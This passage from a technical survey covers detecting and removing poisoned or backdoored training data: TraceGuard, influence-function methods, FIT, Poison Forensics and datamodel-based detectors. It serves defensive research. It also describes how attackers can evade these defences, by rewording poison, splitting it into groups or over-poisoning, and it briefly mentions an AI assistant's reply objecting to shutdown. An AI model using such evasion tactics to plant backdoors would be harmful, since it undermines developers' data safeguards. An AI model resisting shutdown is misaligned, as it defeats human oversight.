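7. Adjust that set and remove it.

TraceGuard makes the decision in step 6 without knowing the poison rate. It tries fixed shares p of the corpus, from 1% to 70%. For each, it calculates the contrast c, the average count from step 5 inside the suspicious set minus the average outside it. It picks the share with the highest p(c − 2), provided that c is at least 1. In an example with invented figures, the average count over the whole corpus is 0.5, because the count covers the top 10% of each of the five rankings.

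| Share p | Average count inside | Contrast c | p(c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5 | 4.08 | 0.042 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.78 | 0.078 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.88 | −0.025 |

Here the filter would start with the top 5%. If no share had enough contrast, it would start with the top 1%, so it always removes some pairs.

In step 7, TraceGuard looks for phrases that are frequent in the suspicious set but rare in the corpus, and gathers every example that contains them. If it finds no such phrases, it looks for a sharp drop in the measurements just below the top of a ranking. It then removes the qualifying set with the highest contrast. Against MP-Nav, this adjustment raised recall from 5% to 100% and lowered the false positive rate from 20% to 4%.

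### Results on 19 attacks

The tests covered CLIP-style training, models that write text about pictures, and two attacks first designed for image-only training. On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Among the other filters, the one with the highest recall removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. After training on the filtered data, the attack metric, usually the attack success rate, was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases. The worst exceptions were ToxicTextCLIP, where the few missed examples were enough for the attack to work, and TokenSwap, which still succeeded 39% of the time.

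BadCLIP++ had a success rate of 4% after TraceGuard filtered the data, compared with 89% after the researchers removed the same number of examples at random, so the benefit did not come simply from having less data. Filtering lowered performance on the ordinary task by 19 points for Shadowcast and 14 for MP-Nav. Performance fell about as far when the researchers removed only the poison, so false positives probably did not cause the drop.

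The choice of public model matters far more than a reader would guess from the headline figures. Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with four other pairs of image and text encoders, keeping every other setting the same. Average recall over the 19 attacks was 72%, 67%, 63% and 28% for the four pairs. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to tell which encoder will detect it.

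### Attackers who know TraceGuard

Li and colleagues also let the attacker reword the poisoned text, alter the pictures, or both. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Recall | Success without filter | Success after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100% | 26% | 2% |
| Two wordings | 13% | 34% | 16% |
| Eight wordings | 29% | 12% | 29% |
| BadCLIP++, original | 100% | 87% | 4% |
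| Four wordings | 100% | 87% | 9% |
| Four wordings and altered pictures | 1% | 8% | 10% |

Hiding BadCLIP++ from the filter made the attack ineffective, as expected from the theory. Text-Guided Backdoor was just as effective with two wordings, and TraceGuard then missed most of its poisoned pairs. With eight wordings, filtering seemed worse than not filtering, although the results varied greatly between runs.

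TraceGuard can also fail without an adaptive attacker. When the researchers varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, TraceGuard missed every poisoned example at all four rates they tried between zero and 5%, while removing 10% of the corpus each time. In the main comparison, however, it caught all the poison from the same attack at a poisoning rate of about 0.3%. It also found almost none of the BadCLIP++ examples in two corpora that each contained four attacks, though it found at least 90% of the examples from each of the other three.

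### Removals from clean data

On unpoisoned corpora, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from four. It removed 41% of the CC3M examples in the mixed corpus, compared with 5% when CC3M was filtered alone. It removed only 6% to 7% of the mixed corpus's examples from COCO, a set of photographs with captions written for research. Captions from one source probably look odd next to those from another, so a developer who combines datasets could lose much of one even without an attack.

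The corpora in these experiments ranged from 512 to 591,753 examples. For the largest, the steps that Li and colleagues timed took three to four hours in total on a machine with six H100 processors. The time grew roughly in proportion to corpus size, or more slowly. If it grew proportionally, the same machine would need at least three months to process the 400 million pairs used to train the original CLIP. Huang and colleagues tested their filter on a larger dataset, CC12M, which has about 12 million pairs. The filter did nearly as well there as on CC3M, except against the clean-label attack.

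## Estimating how one training example changes a model

TraceGuard filters the data before training. After training, a defender can ask what the model would have done without one training example. The direct way to find out is to delete the example, train again and compare the two models, which is called leave-one-out retraining.

For CIFAR-10 this would take 50,000 extra training runs, and one run per picture would not be enough, because models trained on identical data still differ when they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. *LoRIF* (2026) averaged out this variation when it measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples individually from the training set of a small GPT-2 language model. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full training set and 50 models with one example removed, or 2,550 runs in total. The same design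 would need about 2.5 million runs for CIFAR-10.

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to machine learning. A year later, the influence attack on outlier filters used the same mathematics.

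### Deriving the formula

Let R(θ) be the average loss on n training examples and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. Koh and Liang assume that R is smooth and strictly convex, so it has only one minimum. The derivation has five steps:

1. Give one example z a small extra weight δ. The best parameters, θ̂(δ), now minimise R(θ) + δL(z, θ).
2. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so ∇R(θ̂(δ)) + δ∇L(z, θ̂(δ)) = 0.
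3. Differentiate this equation with respect to δ and set δ = 0. If H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂, the result is H(dθ̂/dδ) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0. Therefore dθ̂/dδ = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Use the chain rule to find the effect on the loss for a test example:

   dL(z_test)/dδ = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

5. Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting δ = −1/n. The test loss changes by approximately (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

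The last factor, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss on the training example. If the model already fits that example almost perfectly, the gradient is tiny and so is the estimated influence. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the gradient into a change in the parameters. In directions where the average loss curves only slightly, the other examples constrain the parameters only weakly, so a small gradient can move them a long way. The first factor, ∇L(z_test), converts the change in the parameters into a change in the test loss. If the change in test loss is negative, the model would do better on the test example without z.

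Koh and Liang showed why the Hessian matters by leaving it out when they estimated how training examples influenced a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training picture of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test picture of a 7, although many of them made the model less likely to recognise it.

### Testing the formula on an average

The average of a set of numbers is the θ that minimises the mean of ½(θ − x)². The gradient for a number x is θ − x, and H is 1. With 99 zeros and one 100, the average is 1 and the gradient for the 100 is 1 − 100 = −99. The predicted change in θ from removing the 100 is

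−(−99) × (−1/100) = −0.99

The true change is −1, because the remaining numbers are all zero. The error arises because the formula keeps the curvature fixed, while removing one of 100 numbers also removes 1% of the curvature. Dividing −0.99 by the remaining 0.99 of the curvature gives exactly −1.

The error is larger for groups. The next table always has 100 numbers and adds up the separate predictions for all the 100s.

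| Number of 100s | Predicted change for each | Sum of predictions | True change if all are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −1 |
| 10 | −0.90 | −9 | −10 |
| 50 | −0.50 | −25 | −50 |

Ten poisoned points move the average ten times as far as one does, but each has a slightly lower estimated influence than a single poisoned point would have, because the ten have moved the average closer to themselves.

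Coordinated poison can be much harder to detect, because many attacks need a minimum number of poisoned examples. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents to work and the attacker plants 300. Deleting any one of them leaves 299, so the backdoor still works. Each poisoned document therefore has a leave-one-out effect of about zero, and even a perfect estimate of that effect would not reveal the attack.

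*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) explains that researchers add up individual influences anyway because this makes it easy to search for the most influential group. For a given size, the group with the largest predicted effect is the set of examples with the largest individual scores. But the paper finds that ordinary influence functions are comparatively inaccurate for models with many parameters relative to the data, and it proposes a more accurate rescaled version.

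This inaccuracy may come from keeping the curvature fixed. In an average of 100 numbers, each number supplies only 1% of the curvature, so the error is small. In a model with as many parameters as examples, a single example may supply most of the curvature in some direction, which would make the error much larger.

### Cheaper approximations

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang compute H⁻¹∇L(z_test) without writing out the Hessian. They work in small steps, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient, and reuse the result for every training example. This can still take thousands of steps for each test input.

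TracIn (2020) estimates this effect without the Hessian. A training step on z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), which lowers the loss on a test example z_test by about η∇L(z_test)·∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. It does not account for how later training can strengthen or undo the effect of an earlier step.

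*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) keeps an approximate Hessian and applies it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The paper replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which has no negative curvature, and approximates G with a method called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the defender then stores about 3 million numbers instead of a trillion. The paper applies this method only to the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of a language model's parameters, and treats the attention layers as fixed.

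Datamodels take a different approach. The researcher trains many models on random subsets S of the data and fits a linear rule to predict an output from the examples that were present:

f(S) ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summing over the examples i in S

The weight wᵢ estimates the average effect of including example i. Because the rule is linear, it cannot directly represent interactions between examples. But training on random subsets can reveal influence that leave-one-out retraining misses.

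Suppose a backdoor works whenever the training data contain at least six of ten poisoned examples. Deleting one from the full set leaves nine, so the backdoor still works. If each training run instead includes each example with probability one half, a given poisoned example determines whether the backdoor works when exactly five of the other nine are present. This happens in about 25% of runs, so the example gets a weight of about 0.25.

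TRAK is designed to give similar estimates from far fewer trained models. It approximates the network as linear in its parameters and uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a short vector. It then applies the influence formula to these vectors.

| Method | Score for a training example z | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Σ η ∇L(z_test)·∇L(z) over checkpoints | A gradient for each example at each checkpoint | Curvature, and the effects of later training |
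| EK-FAC | ∇L(z_test)ᵀ(Ĝ + λI)⁻¹∇L(z) | One fit per model, then a gradient for each example | Connections between layers |
| TRAK | φ_testᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z)(1 − p) | Compressed gradients, usually from several models | Detail lost in compression, and changes in what the network represents |
| Datamodels | The fitted weight wᵢ | Many training runs | Interactions between examples |

In the table, Ĝ is the EK-FAC approximation to G, and λ is a small damping term that makes the matrix invertible. Φ contains the compressed gradients of all training examples, and p is the probability the model assigns to z's correct label.

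### Accuracy in neural networks

Neural networks violate the derivation's assumptions. Their loss is not convex, training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a small image network. However, the network had only 2,616 parameters, they compared only the 100 most influential examples, and they continued training from the existing weights instead of retraining from scratch.

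Basu and colleagues later reported much poorer results, which Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) discuss in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* The estimates' accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of regularisation, the method of approximating the inverse Hessian and the choice of test example. Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates are often "fragile" and "erroneous".

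Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

1. An influence function describes a change to the current weights, while retraining starts from scratch and may end at a different solution.
2. Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
3. If training stopped early, further training changes the model even when the data stay the same.
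4. The formula uses a straight line to approximate a curved response.
5. The calculation of the inverse Hessian is inexact.

The first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement in every task Bae and colleagues tried. They therefore argue that influence functions accurately estimate a different effect, that of adjusting the finished model to raise its loss on one example while keeping its weights and its other predictions almost the same.

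The next table shows how well influence estimates for handwritten digits correlated with retraining from scratch and with this local adjustment.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Local adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples for each network, so the figures in the middle column are imprecise, but the difference between the columns is very large. They consider answering the local question good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful to a defender who wants to know whether filtering and retraining would remove a backdoor. The error from the straight-line approximation also rose sharply as they removed more examples, which is a problem for detecting any attack that uses a group of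 poisoned examples.

Some of the apparent error comes from randomness in retraining. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) studies the linear datamodeling score, the standard measure of accuracy. To compute it, researchers train models on random subsets of the data and correlate the models' outputs with an influence method's predictions. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, changing the random seed caused 3.4 times as much variance in the output as changing the subset.

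With that much noise, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 if researchers trained one model per subset, and about 0.77 if they averaged five. A single example has a much smaller effect than a whole subset, so noise should be an even bigger problem in leave-one-out tests. A high score on random subsets is also weak evidence that a method works on coordinated poison, because a random subset will rarely leave out a whole poisoned group.

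### Tests on language models

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several methods under favourable conditions. They trained existing language models on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out one passage each time and keeping everything else identical to remove random variation between runs. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss, and the time needed to score the passages for 64 test inputs on one B200 processor.

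| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 seconds) | 0.43 (7 minutes) | 0.40 (57 minutes) |
| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 seconds) | 0.33 (5 minutes) | 0.37 (6 minutes) |
| AdamW-influence | 0.76 (28 seconds) | 0.64 (2 minutes) | 0.63 (3 minutes) |

TrackStar compresses gradients much as TRAK does. Unlike TracIn, AdamW-influence follows the effect of each passage through the later training steps, and this version uses only some of the parameters to save time. AdamW-influence was the most accurate of the three methods on every model. All three did worse on the two larger models than on GPT-2, even though training lasted only 16 steps.

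Yu, Wang and colleagues' benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) comes closer to the problem of coordinated poison. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the constant output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. If N documents taught a fact, they counted how many of them were among the N highest-scoring documents.

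With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. TracIn found less than 35% throughout. A simple keyword search did well because the made-up names appeared in both the questions and the documents.

Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Once the model has learned a fact well, the words that taught it the fact produce almost no gradient. The same should happen with backdoor poison that a model has learned to near-zero loss.

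Removing the factor 1 − p and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one test with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the share found by a plain comparison of gradients from 1% to 100%.

Results on ordinary text are mixed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertain convergence. They also give a more fundamental reason, which is that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting training data.

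Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. On average, the high-influence examples were relevant, but did not always contain the fact or pattern itself. The paper also describes a more encouraging experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which deleting the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern reduced a model's grammatical accuracy more than deleting the same number of random sentences.

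### What it costs to score a large corpus

Scoring every passage in a pretraining corpus requires a gradient for each, which Grosse and colleagues estimate would take as much computation as pretraining. They searched only part of the corpus, and reduced the computation by scoring passages for many test inputs at once. They also tried using keywords to select 10,000 candidate passages for each test input, but this can miss influential passages that share few words with the input.

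Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, processing 5.6 passages of 512 tokens per second on four H200 processors. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 390,000 processor-hours. Checking the results by retraining takes additional processor time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 processor-hours for such checks in a study of grammar.

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used influence to look for the training text that makes language models produce toxic output. Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one H100 processor. With faster code and a 160-million-parameter model, it took 7.5 hours. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 7,500 processor-hours, which a large developer could easily supply.

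However, deleting the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of the training data, reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half the data reduced it by a third, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Coalson and colleagues reduced toxicity by up to tenfold when they instead scored individual tokens, subtracted each token's influence on harmless text, and trained the model to avoid the 2% of tokens they selected. They changed both the scoring and the training, so better influence estimates may account for only part of the improvement.

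The small model's scores were still useful for training models several times its size, but this may not hold when the difference in size is much larger. When Grosse and colleagues examined a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down, the most influential passages for an 810-million-parameter model mostly just shared short phrases with the reply. For a 52-billion-parameter model, they were stories about loneliness and survival that had few words in common with it. A small model could therefore miss poison that affects a large model through its meaning rather than its wording.

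## Tracing a model's failure back to poisoned examples

A defender can use influence estimates before anything has gone wrong, by scoring every training example and removing suspicious ones, or after the model makes a particular mistake, by looking for the training examples that caused it. The search is much easier after a mistake because the defender already has an input on which the poison is known to have a large effect.

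### Scanning without a known failure

One score that needs no failure is self-influence, the estimated effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. The influence formula gives this effect when the test example is z itself:

(1/n) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

An example has high self-influence when the model fits it mainly because it is in the training set. This is true of a lone mislabelled photograph, but also of a correctly labelled photograph of a rare animal. Poisoned examples that share a trigger help the model fit one another, so a large group of them could have lower self-influence than clean but unusual examples.

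Without the Hessian H, self-influence depends only on the length of an example's gradient. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) plots these lengths for an attack on images and one on speech. The lengths were a poor guide to which examples were poisoned, and some clean recordings had much longer gradients than any poisoned one.

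The defender can also average each example's influence over a trusted set. This can work if the poison harms ordinary inputs, as the spam attack on common words did, but it provides little evidence of targeted attacks and backdoors.

Suppose a typical clean training picture changes the loss on any input by about 0.001, up or down. A poisoned one has the same effect on ordinary inputs but changes the loss by 0.05 on inputs with the trigger. Its average effect on the loss over a thousand trusted pictures would not distinguish it from a clean one, but its effect on a single picture with the trigger would be 50 times as large as a clean one's.

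### Why influence scores favour high-loss examples

Standard influence scores can miss poisoned examples even when the failure is known. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed this with a deliberately easy test, in which they added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane" to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes. Networks trained without the zeros split handwritten digits almost evenly between the two classes, while those trained with them always labelled new zeros as aeroplanes. The 150 zeros were therefore clearly responsible.

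The researchers then used four influence methods to find which training examples had caused a network to label a new zero as an aeroplane. None of the methods consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

The cause is that examples a model fits well have very small gradients, which also hid well-learned facts in Yu and colleagues' tests on language models. Every gradient contains the factor ∂ℓ/∂a, where a is the model's output, and Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that for common two-class losses, an example with a lower loss always has a smaller factor. The zeros were easy to learn, and their loss was usually several orders of magnitude below that of the other pictures, so their influence scores were tiny.

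The correction is to divide each gradient by its length, which the paper calls renormalisation. Applied to the version of TracIn that scores every example at each checkpoint, this gives a score called GAS. Apart from a constant, it is

GAS(z, z_test) = Σ η · cos(∇L(z), ∇L(z_test))

where the sum runs over checkpoints, η is the learning rate and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Only the direction of each gradient now matters.

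For example, suppose the failed input's gradient has length 1. A clean example's gradient has length 2 and a cosine of 0.05 with the failed input's gradient, while a poisoned example's gradient has length 0.001 and a cosine of 0.8. The ordinary scores are 0.1 for the clean example and 0.0008 for the poisoned one. After renormalisation, they are 0.05 and 0.8.

In the test with zeros, renormalisation improved all four methods, and GAS did best. One method improved by a factor of 25 on a standard measure of ranking quality. Renormalisation also helped on data without poison. When the researchers deleted the examples ranked most influential for an ordinary test picture and retrained, deletions based on the renormalised rankings changed the prediction at least as effectively as those based on the original rankings. This suggests that renormalisation corrects a general fault in influence estimates.

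A long gradient in one layer can still outweigh the gradients of the other layers. In one network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. A variant called GAS-L therefore rescales each layer's gradient separately.

### Finding the target, then its poison

GAS needs an input to explain, and the defender may not know which of the model's outputs are wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd's full method, FIT, looks for the attack's target among a set of inputs that the defender wants to check:

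1. Calculate the GAS influence of every training example on each of these inputs.
2. For each input, subtract the median influence and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort. This gives every training example an anomaly score.
3. Record the κ-th highest anomaly score for each input, where κ is a small number chosen by the defender.
4. Treat the input with the highest recorded score as the likely target.
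5. Remove the training examples with the highest anomaly scores for that input and retrain. Repeat this until the model stops giving the attacker's label.

The influences roughly follow a bell curve for an ordinary input, but for a target, the poisoned examples form a separate group at the top. Using the κ-th score instead of the highest prevents a single odd training example from making an ordinary input look like a target.

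FIT does not require a trusted set, but the inputs under review must include a target. So for a backdoor, the attacker must already have used the trigger on an input that the defender has kept.

FIT identified the targets of two backdoors and a text attack almost perfectly. It did slightly worse on a clean-label polytope attack on images, where the target usually ranked first or second. The next table shows how much data the removal step deleted when the researchers gave it one target.

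| Attack | Poisoned examples | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 30 per digit | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Image backdoor | 150 | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text poison | 50 | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Image polytope | 50 | 65.1% | 0.02% |

Accuracy hardly changed. For the image backdoor, the method removed about 131 poisoned pictures and 49 clean ones. The Deep k-NN paper reports that its method deleted 4.3% of the clean data to stop the polytope attack, although it was not given the target.

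The method keeps deleting examples until the target's label changes, so the attack success rate on the chosen target was necessarily zero in every case. The success rate on other inputs with the same trigger is better evidence. It fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor (6.7% with GAS-L).

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who knows the method. They chose the polytope attack, against which the method had done worst, and changed it to reduce the poison's GAS scores as well as fool the model. The target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28. The removal step found between 18% and 85% of the poison, depending on the pair of classes, which was similar to its results on the unmodified attack in the same set-up. However, memory constraints limited the researchers to 40 poisoned pictures and four models to plan the attack, which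 made it less successful.

The researchers name three cases in which the method may fail. An attack may use fewer than κ poisoned examples, so many that they no longer look unusual (10% of the data, for instance), or examples that are no more influential than clean ones. An attacker could also plant examples that trick the defender into deleting good data, so the researchers suggest capping how much data the defender removes before a person investigates.

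### Poison Forensics

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from one misclassified input. Because poisoned examples work as a group, it tests whole clusters of training data instead of scoring examples individually, checking whether a cluster was needed for the mistake.

Let x_a be the misclassified input, y_a the wrong label, F the trained model and F⁻ the model after forgetting a cluster. They treat the cluster as innocent if

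ℓ(F(x_a), y_a) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x_a), y_a)

In other words, forgetting the cluster did not make the model less confident in its mistake. The procedure narrows down the training set as follows:

1. For each example, calculate the gradient that would push the model's output towards equal probabilities for all classes, as if the model had never learned from the example. To save time, use only weights in the last layer.
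2. Divide the examples into two clusters according to these gradients.
3. Make the model forget one cluster by fine-tuning it to give equal probabilities on that cluster and the usual labels on everything else.
4. Discard the cluster if it passes the test of innocence.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when no further cluster can be discarded.

On a CIFAR-10 model with a simple patch backdoor, the loss on the attacker's label was 0.09. Unlearning an unpoisoned cluster lowered it to 0.02, while unlearning the poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91. For Bullseye Polytope, a clean-label attack, the loss started at 0.61 and changed to 0.39 and 8.81, respectively. That attack needed about 11 rounds of clustering, compared with three for the patch.

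Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, using 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, was at least 98.4%, and recall was at least 96.8%. Each search took from two minutes to 3.5 hours on one graphics processor. Ordinary influence functions had precision and recall below 69% on the simple patch backdoor, and had not finished after 15 days on a model trained on ImageNet.

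The few poisoned examples the method missed may have been mostly harmless. In one attack, the trigger was a pair of real eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Deleting the poisoned photographs the method had missed lowered attack success by 0.08%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02%.

High precision is important because the results may lead to an accusation. If the developer recorded where each example came from, they can trace the flagged examples to a dishonest data supplier or a hacked server. Tracing can also catch poison that an attacker inserted after the data was filtered.

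The test of innocence has a weakness in principle. Suppose the attacker plants two groups of poisoned examples, and either is enough for the attack to work. Forgetting one group leaves the other, so the model keeps making the mistake and both groups could pass as innocent. This can happen only if the clustering separates them. The researchers tried to make it do so, along with other ways of evading the search. These are their results for a face-recognition backdoor with an optimised trigger:

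| Attacker's change | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Make poison resemble clean data | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Add 10,000 examples between poison and clean data | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Push poison into two groups | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.0% |

The first two changes weakened the attack far more than they disrupted the search. Splitting the poison barely weakened the attack, but the two groups never moved far apart, probably because their examples shared a trigger and a target label. The attack on one source class, which had mixed clean and poisoned examples in the network's representations, reduced precision and recall by less than four percentage points. Even when half the data was poisoned, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

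The results are strong, but the tests began with inputs known to be attacks. A deployed model also makes ordinary mistakes, so the defender must decide which errors to investigate. The method needs no trusted set, but it requires the exact misclassified input, the model and the full training data.

When many parties train a model together without sharing their data, the defender cannot inspect the examples directly. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) instead traces a misclassified input to the participants who poisoned the model. *UTrace* (2024) also applies forensics to private collaborative training.

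*Potion* (2024) points out that if a developer deletes only some of the poisoned examples and retrains, the rest can teach the new model the same trigger. It proposes a way to remove the trigger from the existing model when the defender has found only some of the poisoned examples, sometimes just one. Its method reduced accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with 5.7% for an earlier method.

### Triggers that are also natural features

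A defender who has seen a model fail knows that some pattern is causing harm, which may not be clear from the training data alone. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* shows this with two examples from ImageNet. In one, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct labels. The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when they wore a hat. In the other, the researchers left the training data unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was still enough to make the model predict "tennis ball".

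Photographers who happened to take many pictures of cats in hats could have produced exactly the same dataset as the attacker. A detector that receives only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so it must either miss the attack or flag legitimate photographs.

Since a detector needs some assumption to separate the two cases, the paper proposes to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any pattern that a picture either has or lacks. Let g(k) be the model's average confidence in the given label on pictures with the feature, when exactly k training pictures have it. The feature's strength at k is

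s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more such picture helps. If there are p poisoned pictures and the researchers train on a random share α of the data, they assume that the trigger's strength at k = αp exceeds that of any other feature shared by p pictures.

The detector fits a datamodel for each training picture to find the strongest feature. It then searches for a group of pictures that improve the model's performance on one another much more than pictures outside the group do. This avoids the main weakness of self-influence because it measures how much poisoned pictures support each other. The detector doesn't need a known failure or a trusted set, since the poisoned training pictures already contain the trigger.

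The paper proves that the best-scoring group of size p is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin and the datamodels are accurate enough. Finding that group is NP-hard, and the defender doesn't know p, so the researchers try several sizes, run 1,000 approximate searches for each, and remove the pictures that appear most often in the resulting groups.

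The researchers tested eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models for each. Without a defence, the models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of pictures containing the trigger. After the detector removed 10% of the data (20% in one test) and the researchers retrained, this rose to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

An earlier defence called ISPL did slightly better than the new detector in six of the eight tests. ISPL assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data. It did worse in the two tests that used a simple clean-label attack, where the poisoned pictures are correctly labelled and may well improve accuracy on clean data. In one of these tests, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 71% with ISPL and 85% with the new detector.

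### How strong is the strongest-feature assumption?

The paper argues that any successful attack must have a strong trigger. A model trained without poison does badly at giving the attacker's label to pictures with the trigger, and one trained with all p poisoned pictures does well, so g must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. But the detector needs g to rise steeply specifically at αp.

In one of the eight tests, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, the trigger's measured strength was essentially zero. Models trained on half of the pictures had already learned the trigger so well that more poisoned pictures made no difference. Training on 30% of the pictures instead fixed this. The researchers could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned, but a real defender would have to try several values of α, the fraction of pictures used for training, and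 train many more models for each.

An attacker might be able to exploit this by adding far more poisoned pictures than the backdoor needs. Suppose 50 are enough for the backdoor to work fully, and the attacker adds 2,500 to a set of 50,000. A random half of the data would contain about 1,250 of them, and almost never fewer than 1,150, so the defender would never see the steep part of the curve. To get down to about 50 poisoned pictures, the defender would have to train on 2% of the data, or 1,000 pictures, which may be too few to train a useful model. All eight tests used standard attacks, so they do not measure how well the detector handles this one.

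Some clean features are strong too. The paper's example is a rare dog breed, for which a few more pictures quickly improve accuracy. A detector that removes the examples with the strongest features could therefore delete the breed's pictures and leave a weaker trigger in place. The paper responds that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a detector to single out the planted one. This is reasonable as a definition of a backdoor, but it does not help a developer who wants to stop a particular attacker and still have the model recognise rare dogs.

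### Detecting and unlearning poison in summarisation models

Influence-based defences are also beginning to appear for language models. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studies models fine-tuned to summarise documents. The attacker alters some of the training summaries to reverse the sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce a demographic bias. The attack has no trigger, so it affects the model's summaries of ordinary documents. Measuring average influence on a trusted set can therefore work better here than against a backdoor.

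Their defence has three stages:

1. Estimate each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents, and keep the 20% of examples with the largest effect in either direction.
2. Check these candidates for signs of the four attacks. For instance, flag a summary if it is negative and its source document is positive, or if it contradicts the document.
3. Fine-tune the model to increase its loss on the flagged examples, so that it unlearns them. Check the quality of its summaries on another 500 clean documents every ten steps, and stop if it falls too far.

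Across nine models and six datasets with 10% poison, the defence eliminated the attacker's intended behaviour in about 85% of cases, with almost no loss of summary quality. The poisoned models also copied more text from their source documents, and unlearning mostly reversed this.

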